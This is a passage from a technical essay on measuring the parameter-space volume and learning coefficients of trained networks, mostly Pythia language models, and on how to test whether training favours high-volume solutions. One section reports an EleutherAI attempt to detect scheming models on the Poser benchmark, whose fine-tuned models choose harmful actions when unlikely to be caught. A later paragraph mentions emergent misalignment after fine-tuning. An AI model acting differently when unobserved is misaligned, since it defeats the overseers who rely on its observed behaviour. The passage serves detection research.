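2. Find the distance r(u) at which the average KL divergence reaches 0.01 nats, using a binary search.
3. Add up the prior probability along the line from the trained network to that edge. Points further out count for more, because a narrow cone around the line widens with distance.
4. Repeat for many directions (usually 100), take the average, and multiply by the surface area of a unit sphere.

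In symbols,

P = A × average over u of ∫₀^r(u) ρ(θ₀ + tu) tⁿ⁻¹ dt,

where θ₀ is the trained network, n is the number of weights, ρ is the prior density and A is the area of the sphere. With a constant density, this is the formula behind the earlier poisoning tests. Scherlis and Belrose use the Gaussian distribution of the starting weights instead, which keeps the result finite.

### Why random directions underestimate the volume

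An ellipse that extends 100 units from its centre along one axis and 1 unit along the other has an area of 100π, or about 314. In two dimensions, the area is π times the average of r² over all directions, where r is the distance from the centre to the edge. At 45 degrees to the axes, r² is only about 2, which gives an area of about 6.3. About 94% of directions give a figure below the true area. The rest lie close to the long axis and give figures large enough to raise the average to the true area. An estimate from randomly sampled directions is therefore correct on average, but even with 100 directions its typical error is about 70%.

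This gets much worse in higher dimensions, because a random direction has components along all the axes and almost never lines up with the long ones. Suppose half the axes of a high-dimensional ellipsoid have length 100 and half have length 1. Nearly every random line from the center reaches the boundary at a distance of about 1.4, because of the short axes. But the ellipsoid has the same volume as a ball of radius 10, the geometric mean of the axes. With a million weights, an estimate from a typical direction is too low by about 850,000 orders of magnitude. More samples hardly help, because nearly all of them are wrong by a similar amount.

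In terms of curvature, the same problem is that a typical radius depends on the sum of the curvatures along all the axes, whereas the volume depends on their product. *Hessian and Basin volume* criticizes the earlier version of the method for tracking something closer to the sum in practice.

Large overestimates are unlikely, however, because a positive estimate that is right on average has at most a 1 in 10ᵐ chance of being too high by m or more orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose can therefore treat each result as a lower bound and, when two versions of the method disagree, trust the larger figure. Fan and colleagues found that estimates almost always rise with the number of directions, although the ranking of their small networks was much the same with 50 directions as with 500.

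### Sampling the flat directions more often

The solution is to sample flat directions more often, then correct the average for the uneven sampling. For the ellipse, we can stretch each random direction by a factor of 10 along the long axis and shrink it by a factor of 10 along the short one. In coordinates rescaled the same way, the ellipse is a circle of radius 10, so every direction gives an area of exactly 100π.

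For a network, the ideal stretch along each axis is one over the square root of the curvature. Calculating every curvature in a large model is impractical, but Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, is a rough substitute. Scherlis and Belrose divide each weight's component of the random direction by √v plus a small constant, much as Adam does with its steps.

This corrects only for flatness that lines up with individual weights. In the earlier example of a model that computes u + v, the flat direction runs diagonally and the two weights have the same curvature, so rescaling them separately changes nothing. On a digit classifier with 4,810 weights, the full curvature matrix barely improved on plain sampling, even though it includes diagonal directions, while Adam's averages improved the estimate a great deal. Scherlis and Belrose found this surprising and suggest that the flattest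 directions close to the trained network may differ slightly from those in which the neighbourhood extends furthest.

### The estimate for Pythia 31M

The language model they measured was Pythia 31M, a small model from a family that the research group EleutherAI released for studying training. Using 20 passages of text with 10,926 tokens in total, they estimated its local volume at

1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸),

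or one in a number with 360 million zeros.

Such a small volume is not evidence against the volume hypothesis, which concerns the relative volumes of solutions that fit the data equally well. The volume corresponds to about 8 × 10⁸ nats, and Pythia models train on about 300 billion tokens, so under the free-energy formula, a loss improvement of only 0.003 nats per token would offset the small volume.

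During training, the local volume dropped quickly at first and then fell smoothly, at a roughly exponential rate. Scherlis and Belrose had predicted a fall because the negative logarithm of the volume is the length of a message that would pick out the model's behaviour from everything the prior allows, and a model that has learned more should need a longer message. The result is a useful check on the estimator, but it does not favour the volume hypothesis over its rivals. A model should become more complex as it learns, regardless of what determines which solution training finds.

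### Thirty-nine bits per weight

The message would be about 1.2 billion bits long. A 32-bit copy of the model, Analytics Club at ETH Zürich's *pythia-31m*, takes up 122 megabytes. At four bytes per weight, that is about 30.5 million weights, so the estimate comes to 39 bits per weight. But EleutherAI's *pythia-31m* stores each weight in 16 bits, so an ordinary file describes the whole model in less than half that length.

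There are two possible reasons for the excess: the estimate may be far too low, or the trained weights may lie far out in the tail of the initialization distribution, where the prior gives them very little probability. A rough calculation can compare them. If the prior has standard deviation σ, and each weight can typically move by a distance s before the predictions change too much, the cost per weight is about

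log₂(σ / 1.65s) + 0.72k² bits.

The first term accounts for precision and the second for the weights' distance from zero, where k is the root-mean-square size of the weights in units of σ. The table uses σ = 0.02, the value in the model's configuration file.

| Typical room to move, s | Bits for precision | Bits left for distance from zero | Typical weight size this requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.6 | 35.6 | 7.0σ |
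| 0.0001 | 6.9 | 32.3 | 6.7σ |
| 0.00001 | 10.2 | 29.0 | 6.3σ |
| 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 39 | 0 | Close to 0 |

Precision alone cannot explain the last row. If it did, changing each weight by a fifty-trillionth would take the model out of its neighbourhood, yet 16-bit storage already rounds a weight of 0.02 to a multiple of about 0.000015. Most of the 39 bits must therefore come from weights that lie far from zero relative to the prior. A small share of very large weights would be enough, since 1% of the weights at 60σ from zero would alone contribute 26 bits to the average. *Basic facts about language models during training* reports that the weights of Pythia models change rapidly from a Gaussian distribution to one with extremely heavy tails.

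However, the bits added for distance can themselves reflect an underestimate of volume. If a weight has no effect on the predictions but sits at 10σ, it should add zero bits, because any value would work. But random lines from the trained network barely move that weight, so the estimator adds the full 72 bits.

Pythia 31M has many such weights. According to the configuration in *pythia-31m (fp32)*, the model represents each token by 256 numbers and keeps separate tables for reading and writing tokens. After subtracting the weights in the model's six layers, there are enough left for about 50,300 tokens in each table. The test passages contain at most 10,926 different tokens, so at least 39,000 rows of the reading table cannot affect the measurement. These rows hold about ten million weights, a third of the model. If the estimator assigns them the average of 39 bits each, they alone make the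 estimated volume too small by a factor of about 10^(120 million). Adam's rescaling should correct part of this error, since rarely used weights have small squared gradients, but probably not all of it.

### How the cutoff changes the result

The choice of 0.01 nats is arbitrary, so Scherlis and Belrose repeated the measurement with other cutoffs. For Pythia, the volume grew roughly as the cutoff to the power n/2, as expected when the quantity being capped rises quadratically in every direction. A cutoff ten times looser adds 15 million orders of magnitude to the volume, but this only changes the exponent from 360 million to about 345 million.

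The power of n/2 conflicts with estimates of the learning coefficient, which are far lower. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the difference comes from using KL divergence instead of training loss, or from the Gaussian prior. The unused rows suggest that the sampling also contributes. If a third of the weights are free, the exact volume cannot grow faster than about the cutoff to the power n/3 when the cutoff is small. A measured power of n/2 therefore suggests that the random lines reach the edge long before they extend far in the free directions.

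### A network trained to generalize badly

The comparison most relevant to the volume hypothesis used images. Scherlis and Belrose trained two versions of ConvNeXt Atto, a network with 3.4 million weights, on CIFAR-10. They trained one normally and the other to also do badly on a separate "poison" set. This setup is a variant of a test that Huang and colleagues had introduced. By the end of training, the poisoned network had a smaller local volume than the normal one, with or without rescaling.

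This result was the same on held-out images that did not include the poison set and on the clean training images, where the two networks behave alike. The estimator could therefore detect the extra complexity without access to the examples that caused it.

For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the normal network's only at around 30,000 steps, about when its losses on the validation and poison sets began to diverge sharply. Scherlis and Belrose explain that the poison at first makes the network learn less and do worse on all the data, which leaves it with a larger volume. Later the network overfits, which shrinks its volume below the normal network's.

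The crossover means a larger local volume is a sign of better generalization only when comparing networks that fit the training data about equally well. The final result agrees with the volume hypothesis, but it has the same weakness as the earlier poisoning tests, because the poisoned network had an extra task to learn.

### How many neighbourhoods are there?

Like the earlier poisoning tests, the estimator measures the volume of one neighbourhood at a time, not the total volume of all solutions of a given kind. Badly behaved models could each have a local volume of 10^(−361 million), compared with 10^(−360 million) for well-behaved ones, and still fill more of parameter space if they had more than 10^(1 million) times as many separate neighbourhoods.

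Some of the copies are easy to count. Rearranging the hidden units in a layer gives a network that computes the same function but normally lies outside the original's star domain, because networks on the line between the two behave differently. Pythia 31M has 1,024 hidden units in each of its six layers, which gives about 10^15,800 rearrangements. Including them all would change the exponent from 360,000,000 to 359,984,200. Every network with this design has the same number of rearrangements, so they cancel in comparisons between them. Nobody has estimated how many other neighbourhoods work differently inside or make slightly different predictions, which is the number that matters.

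Repeated training runs give some idea of how finely the 0.01-nat cutoff divides the possible models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides ten runs for each of five Pythia sizes, including 31M. Runs of the same size differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. They mostly reached similar accuracy, but their answers to individual multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

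Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) compared the final models of the 410M runs in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* and found a KL divergence of around 0.1 bits per byte between them. At four bytes per token, a typical length for English, this is about 0.28 nats per token, or 28 times the cutoff. Within one run, checkpoints 1,000 steps apart late in training differed by 0.01 to 0.05 bits per byte, or about 0.03 to 0.14 nats per token. If the 31M model behaves similarly, each of its ten runs ended in a different neighbourhood and was still moving between neighbourhoods near the end.

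Mingard and colleagues could compare training with random sampling because a few dozen functions accounted for most of their runs. With neighbourhoods this small, two training runs of a language model would probably never land in the same one, so we cannot measure how often training reaches any of them by counting runs. A comparison would need much broader classes, such as all models that give the same answer to a particular question, and each class could contain an unknown number of neighbourhoods.

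### Later uses of the estimator

Scherlis and Belrose hoped that local volume might eventually help detect scheming, because they reasoned that hidden strategic thinking makes a model more complex. EleutherAI, where both worked, later tested a version of this idea on much larger models. It used *Poser*, a benchmark by Clymer, Juang and Field (2024) that contains 36 fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights. Half of the copies always choose harmless actions in role-play scenarios, while the other half choose harmful ones when they are unlikely to be caught. Clymer and colleagues had paired each harmless model with each harmful one and identified the harmful one in 98% of pairs by adding noise to the models' internal activity.

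Adding noise to the weights, as the volume estimator does, worked much worse. The misaligned models were on average slightly less sensitive to the noise, though they should have been more sensitive, since a smaller volume means a given change in the weights has a larger effect. The volume estimate also separated the two groups poorly. Restricting the noise to the layer that Clymer and colleagues used did not help.

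EleutherAI also tried to detect anomalous inputs by estimating a separate volume for each one. It measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen anomalous input above a normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. Treating inputs with small volumes as anomalous scored 0.38, and a more elaborate version scored 0.57. The best method based on the model's internal activity scored 0.76.

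EleutherAI's earlier experiments on small networks had already given discouraging results. Larger initial weights or more layers should have produced more complex functions with smaller volumes, but the researchers did not observe this. When they trained networks on modular addition, the volume generally fell, as it had for Pythia. But networks with two different activation functions had similar volumes, even though one kind learned to generalize more often. After both sets of results, EleutherAI said it was not planning further research on local volume.

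None of these experiments compared a solution's total volume with how often training finds it, so they do not refute the volume hypothesis, but they weaken the case for using local volume as a stand-in for complexity. The Poser models are a poor substitute for real schemers, because each learned its behaviour from about 1,200 fine-tuning examples that explicitly rewarded it. Still, the one attempt to compare the local volumes of aligned and misaligned language models found no sign that the misaligned ones have smaller volumes.

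## What do learning-coefficient estimates show in billion-parameter models?

Researchers have also estimated the learning coefficient λ of trained language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, more than 200 times as many as Pythia 31M. This coefficient is the exponent that determines how fast the volume of near-optimal weights around a trained model shrinks as the loss tolerance falls.

### How the estimator works

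Nobody can watch that volume shrink in a large model. Researchers instead draw random weight settings w near the trained weights w* and check how much higher their loss is. The draws come from the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

and the estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average of L(w) over the draws − L(w*)).

L is the average loss per token. The inverse temperature nβ sets how strongly the distribution favours low loss, and the localization strength γ sets how strongly it favours weights close to w*. Without the loss term, each weight would vary around its trained value with a standard deviation of 1/√γ.

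SGLD produces the draws by starting from w* and taking noisy gradient steps, each with a small pull back towards w*. Each run is called a chain.

To see why this gives λ, take a direction in which the loss rises quadratically with curvature μ. After the chain settles, the direction adds

½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

to the estimate. A steep direction adds almost 1/2 and a flat one adds nothing, as in the definition of λ. In the earlier two-parameter example with loss (u + v)², the curvature is 4 across the strip and 0 along it. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, the estimate is 0.4999, very close to the true value of 1/2. With nβ = 1 and γ = 100 it is only 0.02, because the pull towards w* keeps the draws from feeling the loss.

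λ is therefore higher when the data constrain more directions in parameter space and leave fewer free or nearly free. Researchers often call 2λ the effective dimension, because it equals the number of constrained directions when the loss is quadratic in each of them.

### Does λ track how far a model can be compressed?

Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, so Urdshals and colleagues looked for an independent check on the estimates. If a model tolerates large changes to its weights, it should be possible to store those weights less precisely. The team took checkpoints from different points in the training of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, and measured how far each checkpoint could be compressed before its loss rose by 0.5 nats.

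The main method was quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a limited set of evenly spaced values. A model that needs more closely spaced values is less compressible.

| Compression method | How the result relates to estimated λ |
|---|---|
| Quantization, with the range of values chosen to minimize loss | The number of values needed rises almost linearly over much of training |
| Quantization, with the range set by the largest weight | The number needed rises, but less linearly |
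| Factorization, which replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones | The share of weights needed mostly rises, but levels off late in training for the largest model |
| Random noise in proportion to each weight | The tolerable noise mostly falls |
| Random noise of equal size for every weight | No simple relation |
| Removing random attention heads and retraining for 1,000 steps | Results too irregular to compare |

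For the best quantization method, straight lines fitted the checkpoints with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit), excluding the checkpoints that fell off the line. The study also stops at training step 90,000 because the original runs seemed unstable after that. The quantization method already failed at that step for two of the small models.

Training time is a more serious problem for the interpretation, because estimated λ and the required precision both mostly rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues found that the required precision gives similar curves when plotted against the training step and against λ. The two quantities can therefore fit a straight line without either one determining the other. The levelling-off under factorization and the mixed results with equal-sized noise also suggest that λ is not the only thing that matters.

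The fits don't test the size of the estimates either. The theory behind them gives the number of bits needed per weight as roughly

(λ/d) × log₂(1/ε),

where d is the number of weights and ε is the tolerated rise in loss. Taking λ = 300, d = 6.9 billion and ε = 0.5, this comes to about 0.00000004 bits per weight, which no real quantization method approaches. The formula omits a constant, which would have to supply nearly all of the bits. Compression can therefore support a trend in λ during training while leaving its actual value open.

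Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the temperature affects their estimates, although in theory it should not. The theoretically recommended inverse temperature is β = 1/log n, which gives an nβ of about 72,000 for a million data points. They could not get stable estimates at that value and used nβ = 30. They therefore compare checkpoints of one model under fixed settings, hoping that any bias stays about the same throughout training.

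### Where do the random draws end up?

Ji and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that the draws may not stay near the trained model. They tested SGLD on the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B at four training checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they let the chains change either one of five parts of the model or all of it. They counted a draw as local only if it hardly changed the model's predictions. Among other conditions, the KL divergence had to be at most 0.02 nats, and accuracy could change by at most two percentage points.

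The table gives the median distance the weights moved, relative to the typical size of a weight, and the loss on closing brackets when the chain could change the whole final model. The unchanged model's loss was 1.38 nats.

| SGLD settings | Distance moved | Chains that ended in the local region | Loss on closing brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak localization, γ between 0.012 and 0.1 | 4.8 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
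| Standard library settings, γ = 100, small steps | 3.0 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Standard library settings, γ = 100, larger steps | 6.9 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Very strong localization, γ = 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

With very weak localization, the chain drifted until the model predicted about as well as a uniform guess among its 50,304 tokens, which has a loss of 10.83 nats. Removing the loss gradient from the updates gave a loss of 11.59 nats, so the noise caused most of the increase in loss.

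The standard settings caused a different failure. The chains still moved the weights by several times their normal size, but the loss gradient also fine-tuned the model on the bracket data. A true λ can't be negative, but the estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 combinations of checkpoint and model part because the average loss fell below the checkpoint's loss.

Stronger localization keeps the draws nearby, but it brings back the problem in the two-parameter example with γ = 100. Ji and colleagues calculate that limiting the movement to 5% of a typical weight takes a γ of about 700,000. The pull towards w* and the noise then determine the draws almost completely, and the loss has no visible effect on where they go. When γ is much larger than nβμ in every direction, the estimate is approximately

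(nβ / 2γ) × (sum of all the curvatures).

This quantity sums the steepness of the directions, whereas λ counts how many of them the data determine. In principle, raising nβ along with γ would make the estimate count directions again. Ji and colleagues tried this with a more exact sampler on seven parts of the model, but the chains often failed to settle at inverse temperatures of 100,000 and above.

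They did not test the settings that Urdshals and colleagues used, which were γ = 300, nβ = 30 and adaptive step sizes. Those settings would probably have the same problem. If the chains converged, a weight that doesn't affect the loss would have a standard deviation of 1/√300, or about 0.058, which is more than twice the size of a typical weight in Pythia-1B. The chains ran for only 100 to 200 steps, so the weights may not have spread that far.

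The estimates suggest that the draws went far enough to matter. Since λ̂ is nβ times the average rise in loss, an estimate of 200 at nβ = 30 requires the loss to rise by 6.7 nats per token, enough to destroy most of a language model's ability to predict text. Even if the draws reduced the model to uniform guessing, which has a loss of about 10.8 nats per token, λ̂ could not exceed 30 × 10.8, or about 325. An estimate in the hundreds is therefore close to the maximum these settings can produce, whether the true λ is a thousand or a billion.

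The compression results still have some value. The loss after a large random disturbance measures how fragile a model is, and more fragile models could well need finer quantization. But that loss depends on a wide area around the model, while λ is defined by the limit as the area shrinks to nothing.

### Geometry and function in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues also asked whether the geometry around a model's weights is related to how the model behaves. They needed a task with a known solution method, so they had the model predict the correct closing bracket in nested strings such as "( [ ] )". By the end of training, Pythia-1B predicted 59.5% of the closing brackets correctly. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also allowed at that point.

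The model has 144 components: 128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. By switching components off and editing their outputs, the researchers identified 26 that carry out the task. Removing information about open brackets from the components that record it cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same amount of random information had almost no effect.

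The researchers then followed all 144 components through 154 training checkpoints. They measured geometry with the Fisher trace, which is the sum of the curvatures of the KL divergence with respect to a component's weights. They measured function by how much the model's predictions changed when they switched the component off. Changes in the two measures between neighbouring checkpoints had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51, so the rankings of the changes tended to agree even after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The correlation was positive for 97% of the components.

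That figure is for the Fisher trace, which adds up curvatures, so it doesn't support λ estimates. Most of the agreement also comes from a trend that all components share. When Ji and colleagues replaced a component's own effect with the median effect of all 144, the correlation was still 0.50. The partial correlation was only 0.15 when they did not take changes between checkpoints.

They also used the full range of curvatures to count the directions steeper than some threshold, which is a measure closer to λ. Changes in this count were more specific to the component, correlating at 0.40 with its own effect and 0.13 with the median effect. But for the 26 components that solve the bracket task, the correlation was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that such a component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrain.

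For example, suppose a model with one weight, θ, outputs sθ plus random noise with a variance of 1, where s is a constant, and training has set θ to 1. The data determine θ for any nonzero s, so λ is 1/2. Setting θ to zero changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of s²/2 nats. By that measure, doubling s makes the weight four times as important, but λ stays the same.

At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues estimated λ for each component, using an exact sampler that stayed close to the trained weights. Ranking the components by these estimates gave a correlation of 0.64 with ranking them by the effect of switching them off on the bracket strings, but only 0.16 on brackets in ordinary text. The estimates also had a correlation of 0.997 with the Fisher trace, so at the sampling temperature used they contained almost no information beyond curvature. Drawing every weight from the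 same range, instead of scaling the range to the size of the weights, raised the correlation on bracket strings to 0.86, although the true λ does not depend on such choices.

### How many directions do the data pin down?

The two ways of measuring a neighbourhood give very different values of λ for Pythia 31M. The model's local volume grows as the cutoff to the power n/2, where n is the number of weights. This corresponds to a λ of about 15 million, as if the data determined every weight. Urdshals and colleagues got estimates in the hundreds for the same model.

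Using KL divergence, one of the two causes that Scherlis and Belrose suspected, would push the estimate toward full dimension, because a limit on KL divergence rules out more weight settings than a limit on training loss. But Ji and colleagues also used KL divergence and found nothing close to full dimension. By a rough calculation from their figures, the count for a typical attention head at the end of training was about 2,000 at one of their finer thresholds. A head has 2.1 million weights, so its λ could be as high as a million. But bracket strings are much less varied than ordinary text, and more varied data would probably constrain more directions.

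The other possible cause, the Gaussian prior, can distort how the volume grows at the cutoffs that Scherlis and Belrose used. It doesn't change the exponent in the limit of a very small cutoff, because that exponent is the same for any prior with a smooth, positive density around the trained weights.

The way they sampled is a better explanation, because random straight lines give the wrong exponent even in the two-parameter strip. A line that leaves the centre at an angle φ reaches the edge at a distance of

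r = √ε / |cos φ + sin φ|.

The true area grows as √ε, so λ is 1/2. The area estimate is proportional to the average of r², which for any fixed set of lines is proportional to ε, so it wrongly suggests λ = 1. Only a line that runs almost exactly along the strip would reveal the free direction, and in 30 million dimensions a random line practically never does. Whenever the KL divergence rises quadratically along the sampled lines, the estimated volume grows as ε^(n/2), however many directions are free.

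Neither the volume's exponent nor the SGLD estimate is a trustworthy measure of effective dimension. Using random lines raises the exponent to its maximum, and the SGLD estimate can't exceed a few hundred at nβ = 30.

Estimates may not settle on a single number at any tolerance researchers can reach. Ji and colleagues found a continuous range of curvatures in Pythia-1B, with no gap between steep and flat directions. Making the threshold ten times finer increased the number of directions counted about fourfold, and sevenfold or eightfold at the finest levels they examined. The count did not level off anywhere in the range they examined. A posterior based on ten trillion tokens would distinguish directions far flatter than any they measured. We therefore can't tell from current estimates whether the λ differences in the free-energy formula are in the hundreds or the hundreds of millions for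 large language models.

### Testing the sampler where λ is known

The obvious way to calibrate the estimator is to run it on models whose λ is known from theory. Urdshals and colleagues cite earlier work in which SGLD gave accurate estimates for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in a row. Like language models, these networks have many free directions, but their loss landscape is much simpler.

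Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, studied the problem of negative estimates, which can arise at any checkpoint that is not at a minimum. Suppose the loss has a constant slope g near the checkpoint and no curvature. The draws then drift downhill, and the usual estimate comes out at −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. An alternative formula uses how much the loss varies between draws,

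λ̂ = (nβ)² × variance of L(w),

and needs no reference loss. It can't be negative, but on the same slope it gives (nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, so the slope still distorts the result.

Evaluating the loss on small random batches adds noise. Cai estimated this noise by evaluating each draw several times, and subtracted it. The corrected method came close to its targets on two toy losses, u² and u²v², which both have a λ of 1/2. In small networks trained on MNIST, the noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40. The corrected values fell and later rose again, while the uncorrected ones kept falling between epochs 40 and 100.

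Exact values now exist for some models with more of the structure of a transformer. Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, derived λ for an attention head that learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" head on data arranged as a graph. Training changes only two matrices, each with d rows and k columns, and only their product affects the output. If the teacher's product has the full rank k, then

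λ = (2dk − k²)/2.

For d = 64 and k = 8, there are 1,024 weights and the learning coefficient λ is 480, slightly below the maximum of 512. If the teacher's rank is 4, λ at the solution analysed falls to 366. Curvature accounts for 248 of this, and the other 118 comes from directions in which the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic. An estimator that measures only curvature would therefore miss about a third of the total.

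Varadarajan and colleagues leave testing SGLD and other samplers against these values to future work. Such a test would be more demanding than one on toy losses, but it would still cover only one small part of a transformer. It could show that a sampler fails, but success would be weaker evidence that the sampler works on a model with billions of weights.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives rewards. There is no correct next token to predict, so the usual definition of λ does not apply. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) replaced the loss with regret, the difference between the best possible expected reward and the one the agent gets. They proved a version of the free-energy formula in which λ describes how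 the volume of low-regret weights shrinks. The proof covers an idealized form of Bayesian learning, and they used it to predict that ordinary training should move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

One experiment used an agent that looked for cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and in a random place in the rest. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it still headed for the top-left region, but passed through the cheese on the way if it could. Finally it went straight to the cheese. At each transition between these behaviors, regret dropped sharply and the estimated learning coefficient, λ, jumped.

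The matching jumps are better evidence than two curves that drift in the same direction, because they link λ to particular changes in behaviour. But growing complexity, like the fall in Pythia 31M's local volume, doesn't show that training favours volume. The grid experiment is also very different from reinforcement learning in a language model.

### Comparing one solution with another

λ describes the surroundings of weights that training has already reached. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, keep this separate from the question of how training got there. They derived λ for small networks that learn modular addition, where a solution that memorizes the training examples competes with one that generalizes. At similar loss, a Bayesian posterior ends up favouring whichever has the lower λ. When training moves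 from one to the other, if it does so at all, depends on the optimizer.

Even the Bayesian ranking applies to one neighbourhood at a time and, like local volume, doesn't account for how many neighbourhoods of each kind there are. The Pythia studies follow each model along a single training run and don't compare different solutions at equal loss. They can therefore show how the region around a model's parameters changed during training, but not how likely training was to reach that region.

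## Which experiments could test the volume account on the largest models?

To test whether training favours solutions that occupy more volume, one has to measure how much of parameter space each kind of solution occupies and how often training ends in that same kind. Learning coefficients and local volumes provide at best part of the first measurement.

The five experiments below compare the volume account with an optimizer account. In the optimizer account, the outcome depends on the update rule and the path from the starting weights, so how often training reaches a solution need not match the volume of its basin. The designs are proposals, except for the parts credited to a source, and nobody appears to have run any of them in full on a large language model.

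### Counting where repeated runs end

The most direct experiment extends the method of Mingard and colleagues to language models. Researchers would train or fine-tune a model many times, changing only the seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data. They would then sort the finished models by their behaviour on inputs unlike the training data, and compare how often each kind of behaviour appears with its volume. Under the volume account, a kind with nine times the volume of another should appear nine times as often. The optimizer account allows other frequencies, which could change with the learning rate even if the volumes stayed the same.

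Language models split into kinds in this way. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early transformer, to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples like the training data, but accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". The worst copies behaved as if a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words.

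*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the copies with the shortcut and those without it lie in separate low-loss regions. The weights of all 100 copies are public, so they would be a good first case for comparing the frequency of each kind of copy with the volume of its region.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner split in small transformers that learned to turn statements into questions. The training questions fit two rules. One moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, as English does, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Given "The dog that can bark does sleep", the English rule produces "Does the dog that can bark sleep?" and the other produces "Can the dog that bark does sleep?" Among six-layer models trained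 with 80 different seeds, most always followed the English rule, while some always followed the other.

They also saw a split in Qwen2.5-0.5B after they replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights and trained it further. When 10% of the new data came from a multiple-choice test, some of the 80 runs learned to answer in the required format and others scored near zero. The overall training loss showed no such split.

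Public data on repeated pretraining are scarcer. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) studied an early release of Pythia models trained with different seeds. They found that the seed had very little effect on how well the models predicted text with simple word statistics at each stage of training. The larger PolyPythias release followed in 2025, and van der Wal and colleagues list several other such suites.

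| Models | Runs | Availability or limits |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned by McCoy and colleagues | 100 | Public; all start from the same pretrained weights |
| MultiBERTs, pretrained from scratch | 25 | Public; intermediate checkpoints for only 5 runs |
| GPT-2, 124 and 355 million weights | 10 | 600 checkpoints per run |
| Pythia, early release | 10 each at 14, 70 and 160 million weights; 5 at 410 million | Public |
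| PolyPythias | 10 each at 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights | Public; 154 checkpoints per run |
| Llama-2-7B design, trained on 210 billion tokens | 10 | Not public |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1.5B, partly reset by Zhao and colleagues | 80 per data mixture | Only the last layers start from random weights |

Two of the ten PolyPythias runs at 410 million weights had sudden jumps in loss and ended with unusual accuracy, so they would not belong in a comparison at equal loss. Unlike PolyPythias, a new set of runs should vary the starting weights and the data order separately, because the volume account treats the starting weights, but not the data order, as draws from the prior.

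The main confounder is timing, because two runs that look like different kinds of model at step 50,000 might be the same kind at step 100,000. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested all 50 PolyPythias runs on tasks such as continuing a repeated list of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten runs at 160 million weights and all ten at 410 million did. The step at which the ability appeared varied widely between seeds.

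Fine-tuning has a similar problem, because the outcome can depend on when training stops. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) repeated the emergent-misalignment experiment on 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion weights, and only two consistently became broadly misaligned across seeds. With medical training data, stopping early prevented a spread to general untruthfulness in 67% of cases. Researchers would therefore have to count outcomes at several stopping points and use the counts only if the frequencies had stopped changing.

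The volume of a kind also depends on the rule used to sort models into kinds. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that Pythia-14M models trained from different seeds learn to interpret ambiguous words along very similar trajectories but place the key attention heads in different layers. If models are sorted by behaviour, the volume of a kind has to include all of these internal arrangements.

Larger models may also vary less between seeds, leaving less variation to sort. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between five Pythia seeds at each size. The seeds grew apart early on, then slowly became more alike again in the larger models. In the smallest models, they ended about as far apart as they had started. Predictions of rare words varied the most, so a test on large models would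 work better with unusual inputs than with ordinary text.

### What a hundred runs can resolve

If 99 of 100 runs end at one kind of solution and one ends at another, the ratio is 99 to 1, and its natural logarithm is 4.6 nats. This is the largest ratio that 100 runs can show, and they measure it poorly. A standard 95% interval for the true frequency of a kind that turns up once runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, and a kind that never turns up could still have a frequency of 3%. Ten runs, the most available at any Pythia size, can show at most 9 to 1, or 2.2 nats. The limit rises slowly with more runs, to 6.9 nats for a thousand and 13.8 for a million.

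Volume estimates have errors on a completely different scale. Estimates from plain random directions can be too small by millions of orders of magnitude, and a million orders of magnitude is 2.3 million nats. For a region shaped like an ellipsoid, Scherlis and Belrose calculate that the logarithm of the estimate from one random direction has a variance of about

n³ / (2(n + 2)) × (variance of the curvatures) / (mean curvature)²,

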